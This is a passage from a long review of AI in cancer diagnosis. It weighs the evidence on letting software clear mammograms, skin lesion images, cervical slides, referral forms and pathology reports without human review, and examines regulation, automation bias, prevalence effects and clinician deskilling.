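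NHS England advises hospitals to consider starting with a second read and to move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". The advice sets no number of cases or missed cancers that would justify the move, so each hospital has to decide when it is confident enough. NHS England also wants patients to give informed consent before DERM analyses their images.

Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* lists 25 NHS partners but doesn't say how many have dropped the second read. The company estimates that dropping it would save a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals about 900 dermatologist appointments and £60,000. It also tells hospitals that the company alone is responsible for gathering evidence. This may make DERM easier to adopt, but it leaves the company in charge of much of the evidence on cancers DERM misses. A hospital that takes no part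 in collecting data would have trouble finding out about missed cancers among its own patients.

### The cervical slides that nobody read

Laboratories tried clearing cervical screening slides by machine decades ago. For a Pap test, a laboratory worker searches a slide of cells under a microscope for a few abnormal ones. *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* (Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart, 2009) describes how a machine called AutoPap began as a second check on slides that people had already read. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it to screen slides first. *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*, in Oncology NEWS International, reports that the approval followed a study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories.

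The machine, later renamed FocalPoint, ranked slides by how likely they were to contain abnormal cells. A laboratory could report the lowest-ranked slides, up to 25% of the total, as negative without anyone looking at them. The machine also chose 15% of the negative slides for a human check, more than the 10% that US rules required.

The MAVARIC trial in Greater Manchester tested both this kind of clearing and a system in which the machine picks out parts of the slide and a person looks only at those. Laboratories collected 73,266 samples between 2006 and 2009 and randomly assigned about two-thirds of them to be read both with and without the machine. As in AITIC, reading each slide both ways showed what each method missed.

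In *Automation-assisted versus manual reading of cervical cytology (MAVARIC)*, Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues found that reading cervical slides with a machine's help was 8% less sensitive than manual reading for precancerous changes that need treatment (relative sensitivity 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.95). They therefore advised against machine-assisted reading. Staff could read 60 to 80% more slides a day with the machine, but found the work more monotonous.

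*MAVARIC*, the full trial report (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), found that in most of the missed cases the machine had shown the reader the abnormal cells and the reader had not recognised them. The slides that FocalPoint marked as needing no human review made up 22% of all slides but contained only 3.1% of the precancerous changes that the trial detected. Kitchener and colleagues called the no-review function very reliable and thought it could save money, even if laboratories kept a quick manual check for quality control.

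MAVARIC is thus a reason not to assume that a pathway is safer because it has a human in it. It doesn't settle the matter for mammograms, because most precancerous changes in the cervix take years to become cancer, and a woman whose precancerous change is missed will often have another test in time. FocalPoint also cleared a smaller share of cases than AITIC, which cleared 64% of examinations. A 3.1% loss is not obviously small, given that the machine removed less than a quarter of the work.

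Digital cytology now mostly keeps a human reader. MLO's *Hologic announces FDA-cleared digital cytology system* (2024) reported the clearance of Hologic's Genius system, which scans a slide of up to 100,000 cells and displays the most relevant ones in a gallery. The main view has 30 images, with up to 30 more available. Under FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, a cytologist or pathologist must review the whole gallery and make the diagnosis, so the system can't clear a slide on its own. It resembles the form of automation that did worse in MAVARIC, though its software is far newer.

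Clearing may also be less useful than it once was. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cytology*, many programmes now test for human papillomavirus (HPV), the cause of most cervical cancers, before anyone looks at cells, and use cytology mainly to sort the women who test positive. This removes many of the plainly normal slides that FocalPoint would have cleared. Researchers are still working on full automation. In *Clinical-grade autonomous cytopathology through whole-slide edge tomography*, Nitta, Sugiyama and colleagues (2026) tested a three-dimensional slide-scanning system on 1,124 samples from four centres. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored from 0.89 to 0.97 across the centres at separating slides with high-grade changes or worse from the others. They present it as a basis for autonomous triage, but note that existing tools still rely on people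 to interpret the images.

### What the rules allow

On 2 September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced that its mammography triage system had received a CE certificate, which a medical device needs before it can be sold in the EU. According to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026), the certificate allows the system to report some mammograms as normal without a radiologist. Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, says the system is the first breast-screening AI with this permission. PRAIM and the Norwegian study of a million examinations used earlier versions of Vara's software.

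A certificate lets a company sell a product for a stated purpose, but doesn't oblige screening programmes to use it that way. In July 2026, the European Commission's guidelines still suggested two human readers with AI support. Vara's certificate also doesn't cover other companies' products. ScreenPoint Medical states that neither the CE certificate nor the FDA clearance for Transpara, the system used in AITIC, covers autonomous use.

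Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will also require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to a degree that fits the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The article requires two people to confirm a result only when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, so it doesn't seem to require a doctor to look at each mammogram. But a hospital would find it hard to argue that its staff can override a wrong result if they never look at any cleared cases.

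This duty does not yet apply. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Programmes could therefore use AI to clear mammograms for almost two years before the oversight duty takes effect.

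In the UK, whether AI can clear a case without a human reader depends on the disease. NICE lets hospitals discharge people with suspected skin cancer without a clinician seeing the images, while English breast screening requires two readers outside trials such as EDITH. The shortage of dermatologists and the waiting lists may explain this difference better than the number of cancers a human check would find, which is higher for skin. In north-west England, a second read of DERM's benign results found one cancer per 78 reviews, while a single reader in Córdoba's breast screening would have needed about 3,300 reviews to find one. Three of the four skin cancers were of the least dangerous type, but the rate for skin is still higher without them.

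In the United States, federal rules require every mammography report to name the physician who interpreted the images, so a clinic could not leave a mammogram entirely to software even if the FDA cleared a product for that use. State rules can be another obstacle. In spring 2026, Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, asked other hospital chiefs why they should not push to change New York's rules, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*. Katz proposed that AI read the images first and radiologists give a second opinion on those it flagged.

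### Harder cases, or a reader for everyone

People who favour letting AI clear cases argue that radiologists' time is scarce and that spending it on a mammogram that is almost certainly normal does little good. The AITIC team, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, points out that radiologists working without AI miss more cancers than the AI strategy did. That was true in the trial, but it is mainly a reason to give radiologists AI support. It would support clearing only if a service could not provide both that support and a human reading of the low-risk cases.

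David Lubarsky, who runs a hospital network in Westchester, New York, told the same meeting that when the network's AI calls a lower-risk woman's mammogram negative, it is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. This false omission rate of 0.03% is hard to interpret without knowing how many women had cancer and how the hospitals found the missed cancers. The comparable figure in AITIC was at most 5.5 in 10,000, excluding cancers that the standard readers also missed.

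The argument is more persuasive in dermatology. If dermatologists spend their time confirming that benign moles are benign, people with cancer or painful skin conditions such as psoriasis wait longer for a diagnosis. These delays do harm that isn't included in a count of missed cancers. NICE's assessors estimated that autonomous use could roughly halve the number of eligible lesions that go on to a dermatologist. However, NICE's committee doubted that this would free up much capacity overall, because many discharged patients might join the non-urgent queue instead.

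Opponents argue that every patient should get a human reading until follow-up shows that letting the AI clear cases is safe. Two American radiology societies asked the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI, including software that identifies normal examinations, partly because there were no agreed criteria for showing that it would work equally well at other hospitals (Ridley, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*). The objection still applies to AITIC, which tested one version of one product in one programme.

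A review by radiologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, found that estimates of the share of interval cancers AI could have caught ranged from 5 to 78% across retrospective studies. Hannah Milch, who co-wrote the review, says in Green Prophet's *AI is finding cancer tumors faster, but this jury is out* (2026) that finding a cancer in old images is very different from showing that routine use of AI would have led to an earlier diagnosis.

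Patients seem to prefer keeping a clinician involved. Earnshaw and colleagues cite research in which most patients welcomed AI as an aid to a clinician in diagnosing skin cancer, but only a minority wanted it to act alone. The lay members of NICE's committee preferred a face-to-face assessment and worried that people would not trust an all-clear from software and would go back to their GP. If many did, the saving would shrink. NHS England's consent rule at least gives patients a choice, but a woman can make that choice only if the screening programme tells her that AI alone might read her mammogram.

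AITIC already gives an upper limit for the cancers its readers would have caught among cleared women, and follow-up data on interval cancers won't change it. Asking for those data is reasonable, but the more important gap is that nobody knows whether the number would stay as low with another product, on other machines or after a software update. Only local comparisons and continued checking can show that. Elías-Cabot and colleagues themselves say in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* that clearing would need automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI's performance.

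For breast screening, keeping one reader on the low-risk cases looks like the better choice for now. It takes a few hundred hours for 31,000 women, would probably catch about half the cancers missed if the AI cleared those cases alone, and keeps a record of what a person would have decided. A programme so short of readers that women wait months for results might reasonably choose differently. In dermatology, the case for autonomous use is stronger because waiting lists are already harming patients. Checking the AI is also more important there, since second readers at the trust in north-west England found four cancers in three months. A hospital that stops reading DERM's benign results should keep reviewing a sample of them, because it will otherwise learn of a missed cancer only if the patient comes back.

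## Using AI to sort referral forms and pathology reports

Much of the evidence about a possible cancer reaches a hospital as text. GPs send referral forms and letters, and pathologists write reports on biopsies. AI can read and sort these documents, so that a person sees some first and others late or never.

The evidence on whether AI can safely sort referral forms and pathology reports is far weaker than the evidence on AI in mammography, which includes a large randomised trial, MASAI. A 2025 test on urgent bowel cancer referrals used 111 invented forms, so it could not measure missed cancers in real patients. Studies of pathology reports are much larger and use real documents, but they mostly measure whether software agrees with a cancer registry's records, not whether diagnoses were delayed.

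### Where a miss can arise

A GP who suspects bowel cancer fills in a referral form with tick boxes and free text. Software turns the page into machine-readable text, and a language model extracts fields such as age, symptoms and test results. A set of rules then compares these fields with the referral criteria. Depending on the result, the patient goes straight to a test or to a clinic, or the system flags the form for a person to check.

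| Step | How a miss can arise | Can a person spot it from the form alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The GP fills in the form | The GP leaves off a symptom | No, unless another part of the form mentions it |
| Software reads the page | It turns a handwritten "Y" into an "N" or overlooks a tick | Yes |
| The model extracts the fields | It reads "no weight loss but some bleeding" as no bleeding, or puts a result in the wrong field | Yes |
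| Rules apply the criteria | A minimum age excludes a 35-year-old with typical symptoms | Yes, if the person judges the patient and doesn't just check the rule |
| The system routes the case | The model is confident about a wrong value, so no flag appears | Yes, but only if somebody opens the form anyway |

Better software should reduce the reading and extraction errors. It can't recover a symptom that the GP never wrote down.

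### RAPTOR: 111 invented referrals

*RAPTOR* (Abioye, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the medical imaging conference MICCAI, tested the reading and extraction steps. Two colorectal surgeons and a gastroenterologist each wrote roughly 37 referrals, with typed and handwritten text, tick boxes and deliberate flaws. Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, then extracted the fields. Where a model's answer differed from the clinicians', two consultants who triage bowel referrals judged whether the difference was a real error.

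GPT-4o-mini got 94.8% of fields right and DeepSeek-R1 93.7%, in about a tenth of the time clinicians took. These averages overstate how well the models performed, because the GP's fax number counts as much as a symptom. The table also shows each model's confidence in its answers.

| Field | GPT-4o-mini: accuracy | GPT-4o-mini: confidence | DeepSeek-R1: accuracy | DeepSeek-R1: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
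| GP's fax number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rectal bleeding | 91.9% | 89.9% | 61.3% | 63.0% |
| Change in bowel habit | 88.3% | 84.3% | 61.3% | 63.0% |
| Weight loss | 78.4% | 78.1% | 73.9% | 82.0% |
| Iron deficiency anaemia | 59.5% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 71.0% |
| Test for hidden blood in stool | 88.3% | 89.2% | 91.9% | 97.0% |

For rectal bleeding, GPT-4o-mini made nine errors in 111 forms and DeepSeek-R1 made 43. Abioye and colleagues don't separate errors that omitted a symptom from errors that added one not on the form, so their study doesn't give a false negative rate, even for symptoms. Both models date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

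To catch these mistakes, the system sends fields with low confidence scores to a person. GPT-4o-mini's average confidence is close to its accuracy for most fields, but an average doesn't show whether the wrong answers got the low scores. If the model were 90% confident about rectal bleeding on every form, its average would match its accuracy just as closely, but the scores would not help a person find the nine errors.

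One reviewer for MICCAI, which publishes its peer reviews, similarly objected that it was unclear how often a flagged field would benefit from a human check, or how the checks would affect the speed of triage. Another at first leaned towards rejection, saying the paper gave too little detail about the invented forms and overstated the system's likely impact. MICCAI accepted the paper after Abioye and colleagues replied that 111 forms is about a month's referrals at a major hospital, and that they were preparing a study of 10,000 real ones.

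Research on other kinds of referral is not much more advanced. Lim Fung, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis of the use of natural language*, found ten studies from the five years to February 2024 that compared software with human triage. None focused on cancer referrals. Eight were prototypes, and only one, in Chile, was in live use, where staff could choose to use it to correct human errors. In a British study of spinal surgery referrals, the best model found only 48.6% of the urgent ones. Researchers still often work with invented cases. For example, Paris, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models accurately triage oculoplastic referrals?*, tested five models on 100 hypothetical eyelid and eye-socket referrals.

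### Patients whom nobody refers

Some patients have no referral form because their GP didn't suspect cancer. NICE's *Clinical decision support technologies for identifying possible cancer during primary care consultations* (July 2026) sets out how NICE will assess six tools that search a patient's record during a consultation and prompt the GP to consider cancer. Because it is only a plan, it doesn't recommend any of the tools. It describes the evidence for all six as limited.

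Two of the tools, C the Signs and LEO, can analyse a GP's free-text notes. At least two others, Ardens Clinical and Macmillan Cancer Support's eRATs, rely on coded entries, which GPs pick from a standard list. If a GP types "some blood on the paper" but doesn't add the code for rectal bleeding, these tools can't use that note. NICE warns that this could further disadvantage people who already face health inequalities, because GPs may be less likely to recognise and fully record their symptoms.

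Timing can also cause a miss because eRATs calculates each patient's risk overnight. If a patient first mentions bleeding today, the prompt won't reflect it until tomorrow unless the GP enters the symptom and opens the tool to check. LEO includes a scheduled run outside clinic hours, which looks for patients who met the referral criteria but weren't flagged during the consultation. This could catch a symptom that the GP entered late, but not one missing from the record.

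### Kentucky's pathology reports

The Kentucky Cancer Registry, which counts every cancer in the state, has done one of the more thorough audits of written records. Its staff search pathology reports for cancers they must register. A missed report shouldn't usually delay treatment, because the doctor who ordered the biopsy also receives it. But researchers rely on registries to find interval cancers, so gaps in a registry can make a screening AI look safer than it is.

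*In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (Hands, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 1.4 million Kentucky reports and tested on 418,166 others. The researchers chose the version that missed the fewest reportable cases while wrongly flagging less than 10% of the rest. It missed 0.3% of reportable cases and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the rest. The model the registry had been using, trained on reports from Seattle, missed 1.0% and wrongly flagged 18.3%. On the test reports, switching models would cut needless human reviews from about 48,000 to 25,000.

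The 0.3% represents 478 reports, but it leaves out some possible misses. The Seattle model had called about half of the test reports negative, and no person had read them. The study counted them all as true negatives, so a cancer that both models missed would count as a correct result. This is the same verification bias that affects screening studies. Before November 2023, the registry could not have checked for such misses, because an outside filter held back the reports it classed as negative.

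To test the labels, two specialists independently read 300 reports labelled reportable and 300 labelled non-reportable, and a third settled their disagreements. They overturned 62 of the reportable labels and found one missed cancer, a new diagnosis of chronic myeloid leukaemia, among the reports labelled non-reportable. A person had filed that report under "No cancer", but the new model had flagged it.

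Of those 300 non-reportable reports, 243 came from the group that no person had read, and the specialists found no reportable cancer in those 243. That is encouraging, but a sample of this size can't rule out a miss rate as high as about 1.2%. At that rate, about 2,500 unread reports in the whole test set would contain a reportable finding, five times the 478 known misses.

Hands and colleagues also read 30 of the 478 apparent misses and found nothing reportable in 26 of them. The other four all involved rare conditions. They then read 30 reports that the model had apparently flagged by mistake, and nine did contain a reportable finding. The registry's labels were therefore wrong in both directions, and people could find these errors only by reading the reports.

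Miss rates also varied widely between cancers, which the overall figure does not show. The model missed about 1 in 10,000 breast cancer reports and 1 in 2,000 lung cancer reports, and its miss rates were highest for rare sites such as the tongue and gums. An audit that samples reports at random will include few reports of these rare cancers.

An unchanged model can give different results when other software changes. Routine updates altered how the registry's system extracted text from the laboratories' messages. When the team reran the unchanged Seattle model on reports the model had previously classified as negative, it flagged 1.8% of them.

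### When the document is somewhere else

In *Development and Application of Deep Learning Models for Case Finding From Pathology*, Toh, Kongkamol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 cases at a large hospital in southern Thailand in which their best model disagreed with the cancer registry. In 54 cases, the registry listed a cancer that the model had not flagged. Only nine of these were true misses, mostly borderline conditions such as benign brain tumours that registries still have to record. The other 45 patients had been diagnosed at another hospital, and the local files held only benign follow-up reports, so a person reading them would have missed the cancers too.

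The remaining disagreements were 41 false alarms and five cancers that the human registrars had overlooked. Software can therefore also help catch human errors, provided somebody investigates the disagreements without assuming the existing record is right. In *RadOnc-GPT* (2025), a study of an AI system that labels the outcomes of radiotherapy patients, reviewers traced 30 of 48 disagreements to errors in the reference data and 13 to the model.

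### Speed and accuracy

Software extracts details from reports faster than people do, but usually less accurately. *Using Large Language Models to Automate Data Extraction From Surgical Pathology Reports* tested a language model on 12 questions about each of 84 thyroid reports. The model took 14 seconds per report, while one human reviewer took about two minutes and the other about one and a half. The reviewers agreed with each other on 99% of answers, and the model agreed with them on 89%.

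*Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models* found a similar gap in speed, with people taking 120 seconds per report and the models 11 to 63. People were right 87.5% of the time when judging whether a scan showed no tumour, and every model did worse, which matters because a system that clears cases has to get this judgement right. The models' times exclude human checking, and comparing every answer with the original report would use up much of the time saved.

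Accuracy can fall when a model reads another hospital's reports. In *Digital Registrar*, a model extracted 92.0% of fields correctly from its home institution's pathology reports but 77.5% from outside ones. Leaving out fields that the outside reports never mentioned raised accuracy on the outside reports to 88.0%.

Language models are particularly weak at extracting dates. Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, had five models code the records of 5,939 patients in North Carolina. The best got the exact date of diagnosis or first treatment right about 55% of the time, and came within 30 days about 85% of the time. An error of a few weeks rarely matters for statistics, but it could put a cancer on the wrong side of a screening appointment and hide the fact that it was missed. The better models tended to leave a field blank when the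 notes were unclear, while the two weakest were more likely to guess. A blank is easier to handle because the system can send it to a person.

### An auditor who agrees with the mistake

Suppose a 58-year-old man tells his GP that he has had loose stools for six weeks and has noticed blood. The GP types both symptoms into the consultation notes, but on the referral form ticks "change in bowel habit" and forgets the box for rectal bleeding. At this imaginary hospital, patients with both symptoms go straight to colonoscopy, while those with only one symptom wait for a clinic appointment.

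The AI reads every mark on the form correctly. It records the change in bowel habit, interprets the empty box as "no rectal bleeding" and downgrades the referral. Nothing on the form is smudged or contradictory, so the AI has high confidence in its reading and doesn't flag the form.

A month later, an auditor reviews some of the downgraded cases using the AI's summaries. The summary of this case describes a 58-year-old man with a change in bowel habit and no rectal bleeding. The auditor agrees that he can wait, and the hospital records the AI's decision as correct. Seeing the AI's decision first may encourage the auditor to accept it, but an auditor who hadn't seen it would also agree, because the decision follows from the summary. Auditors could agree with the AI in all of a hundred cases like this without finding any symptoms that the summaries had left out.

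If the auditor had opened the form, they would have seen the empty box and could have called the GP to settle the matter. The GP's notes would have shown the bleeding. If the auditor had neither the form nor the notes, the man's eventual cancer diagnosis would still reveal the miss, as long as somebody linked it to the referral. The hospital could also make such omissions easier to spot by having the AI record an empty box as "not stated" instead of "no". RAPTOR's instructions to its models included a similar rule for missing fields.

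Northwestern University's *AI outperforms doctors at summarizing complex cancer pathology reports* describes a study in which oncologists rated AI summaries as more complete than the ones physicians had written. That may be a good reason to use AI summaries in clinics, but an auditor who reads only the summary still can't tell what it leaves out.

A second AI could help catch some errors. Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) reports on a study by Peter May and colleagues, who used 1,000 synthetic clinical scenarios and planted errors such as wrong chemotherapy regimens and mismatched laboratory values. In complex discharge summaries, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8% of the errors and OpenAI's o4-mini-high found 87.8%. Cancer specialists found 47.8% on average, and a smaller model that can run on a hospital's own computers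 found 35.6%.

Targeted Oncology gives no false-alarm rate, although it says that false positives remain a concern. Without that rate, we can't estimate how much staff time the checks would take or judge how well the model detects errors, since a model that flagged every line would find all the planted ones. Most of the errors in the study contradicted something else in the record. The 58-year-old's form contains no contradiction, so a second AI that read only the form would probably pass it too.

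An audit of written records should therefore start from the original form, letter or report, and include the GP's notes when the auditor can get them. It should later compare the AI's decisions with the patients' diagnoses. *Real-World Validation of PinPoint Blood Tests in the NHS* made this kind of comparison for a different tool, which calculates cancer risk scores from blood tests, in 16,481 patients. Those patients were all on the urgent 28-day referral pathway, but a patient whom the AI downgrades may wait much longer for an answer, perhaps at another hospital, so the auditor will probably need to look for later diagnoses in the cancer registry.

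## Keeping the human reader's judgement independent

The auditor of the imaginary bowel referral agreed with a mistake because the AI's summary left out a symptom. A mammogram reader has the original images, but can still miss a visible cancer if the software has not marked it. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, including when it marks nothing. Readers can also dismiss a correct warning. A service that relies on people to catch the cancers AI misses has to guard against both errors.

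### When the AI fails to mark a cancer

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested 10 readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each read 60 mammograms unaided and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI product from Lunit, while cameras tracked their eyes. The AI outlined any area it scored 10 or more out of 100. The team picked cases on which the AI was often wrong. The AI failed to mark the cancer in 14 of the 40 cases with cancer, and it marked something in 14 of the 20 without.

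For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided (10 cancers found) to 39% with AI (five or six found). With AI, the readers' eyes also settled on fewer spots per second, 0.44 instead of 0.47.

In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes the team as saying that reduced search effort led to the missed cancers. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the number of spots fell by just 6% while the number of cancers found fell by almost half. Some readers may well have looked at the cancer and decided it was nothing, and others may have looked at it without noticing it. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched a CT scan for lung nodules. Researchers had added a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 83%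 of the radiologists failed to notice it.

The AI's false alarms did less damage. For the 14 healthy women whose images it had marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%, although wrong marks might be expected to lower it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one example, a normal mammogram on which the AI had put three marks, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read unaided, but only two did with AI, perhaps because the low scores reassured them. In both groups of cases, the AI made readers less likely to recall the woman, which was right for the healthy women but wrong for those with cancer.

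The test set was small and very different from an ordinary worklist, where fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases are cancers that the AI misses. The readers had little experience with AI, the study used only one product, and the unaided reading always came first. The 32-point drop is therefore good evidence that the problem exists, but it can't be used to estimate how large the problem is in a real service.

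Even a drop that large doesn't necessarily make AI harmful overall. If the software fails to mark 10% of cancers and readers' sensitivity for those falls by 32 percentage points, the programme misses about 3 more of every 100 cancers. A rise of 3.6 points in sensitivity for the other 90% would offset this. Readers in MASAI could therefore do better with AI even if some were prone to automation bias.

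Gommers, Verboom and colleagues also tracked readers' eyes in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, and their results look much better for AI. Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI, they looked at 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, but spent longer on the cancers, and their overall accuracy rose from 0.93 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Searching less of the breast does little harm when the AI has marked the right place, but it is dangerous in the few cases where the AI has missed the cancer, which are also the cases where a service most needs a human check.

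### Experience is only a partial defence

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that readers defer to wrong advice. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 80% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and for 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did so for 82% and 46%, respectively. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* reports that the very experienced group had been practising for more than 15 years on average.

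*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, cautions against applying these figures to clinical practice, because the AI was simulated. A wrong BI-RADS category also does not always mean a missed cancer. The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high, which would lead to unnecessary tests. The experiment shows that readers at every level defer to the AI, but it does not show how many cancers they would miss as a result.

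Trainees may be particularly at risk of being misled by AI. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation from October 2026, radiology residents chose the right next step in 84.0% of cases when the AI's risk estimate was right and 67.3% when it was wrong. This drop occurred among early-stage residents, while advanced residents' accuracy held steady.

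### Arbitrators who overrule a correct warning

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite failure in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They sampled 50,000 women from two London screening centres and simulated replacing the second reader with a Google AI system. They excluded some women, mostly because the AI could not process their examinations, which left 45,602. Twenty-two readers worked in pairs to arbitrate 8,732 cases, some from ordinary double reading and some from reading with AI. The women had 39 months of follow-up, so the team also knew about cancers found between screens or at the next screen.

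| When the cancer was found | Cancers | Flagged by the AI or the first reader | Recalled after arbitration | Recalled after arbitration with two human readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At this screen | 352 | 99.1% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Between screens (interval cancers) | 136 | 32.4% | 8.8% | 5.9% |
| At the next screen | 235 | 34.0% | 8.1% | 5.5% |

Before arbitration, reading with AI seemed to detect cancers much earlier. The AI or the first reader had flagged 44 of the 136 interval cancers, but the arbitrators recalled only 12 of them. Overall, the AI had correctly recalled 93 women with cancer whom the arbitrators then decided not to recall. Of their cancers, 13 were screen-detected, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next screen.

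The arbitrators had some good reasons. The team could check the location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of them the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbitrator who saw normal tissue at the marked spot judged the mark correctly, even though the woman had cancer elsewhere in the breast. In another 20 cases, the AI had marked the cancer but also places where there was none. It had marked the cancer and nothing else in only 24 cases. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had marked only one of the cancers in each.

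Arbitration also spared almost 3,900 healthy women in the AI group a recall, raising specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%. The AI had flagged 3,124 of the healthy women whose cases went to arbitration. The arbitrators correctly overruled it for 2,307 of them, or about 25 for each cancer they wrongly dismissed. If they had accepted all 2,400 AI recalls they overruled, including those for women with cancer, the recall rate would have risen from 3.9% to about 9%. Only about 4% of the additional women recalled would have had cancer, compared with about a quarter of the women recalled in English screening.

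The arbitrators may still have been too strict. Fan and colleagues estimate that in European double reading, finding one cancer is given as much weight as avoiding 111 false recalls, far more than the 25 avoided per cancer here. But that comparison assumes that further tests would have found all 93 cancers, which is doubtful when the AI had marked the wrong place. Some of the cancers found at the next screen may also have done little harm in the meantime.

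Sensitivity over the whole follow-up was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% with two human readers, so the AI could replace a reader without a loss of sensitivity. But most of the early detection it seemed to offer was lost at arbitration. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 readers said they only "somewhat trusted" the software. One of the 22 readers had used AI before.

Readers in Nottingham's eye-tracking study seem to have trusted the AI too much, while those in the London study seem to have trusted it too little. In both studies, a woman with cancer was sent home as a result. One reason may be that screening readers mostly see normal images.

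### Why people miss rare cancers

People are more likely to miss something when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people searched displays for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when only 1% did. The lowest of these rates is close to that of breast screening in England, where about 1% of mammograms lead to a cancer diagnosis.

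In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal worklist, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers in their everyday work than in that session.

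The Swedish study *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) compared old screening decisions with new readings of the same 758 mammograms, half of them with cancer.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study with AI | 75% | 86% |

The readers in the study weren't told how many cases had cancer, but they presumably noticed that many did and recalled women more freely. They also had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and no real patient would suffer from a needless recall, so the prevalence effect may not explain the whole difference.

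With AI, individual readers changed 174 decisions, 168 of them from suspicious to normal. In 57 of those 168, the woman had cancer. After discussing the cases, the readers missed 39 cancers with AI that they had caught without it, and caught 16 that they had missed without it. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues conclude that the AI, which was calibrated for ordinary screening, shifted readers towards its own balance of misses and false alarms.

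This may also explain part of the drop in the eye-tracking study. Two-thirds of its cases had cancer, and the readers' unaided specificity of 21% on the AI's false alarms suggests that they were recalling patients very freely. Their unaided sensitivity of 71% may therefore be higher than in a real service, where readers would have less sensitivity to lose when using the AI.

When AI triages cases, readers of the high-scoring pile see more cancers and may become more alert, but readers of the low-scoring pile see fewer than before. In Córdoba's AITIC trial, standard reading found cancer in about 1 in 160 of all the women, but in at most 1 in 1,800 of those the AI cleared. People tend to miss what they rarely see, so someone who reads only low-scoring cases may be more likely to miss a cancer.

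Readers also get little practice at catching the AI's misses. If the software misses 8 cancers per 10,000 women, as in the made-up example at the start, someone who reads 5,000 mammograms a year will come across about four of them, and some of those won't be visible.

### Do clinicians lose skill when they use AI?

A reader who has relied on AI for years might become worse at reading without it. This would matter when the software fails, as it did for thousands of women in GEMINI, and whenever the service needs an independent check.

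The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 but still did some colonoscopies without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the change, and in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

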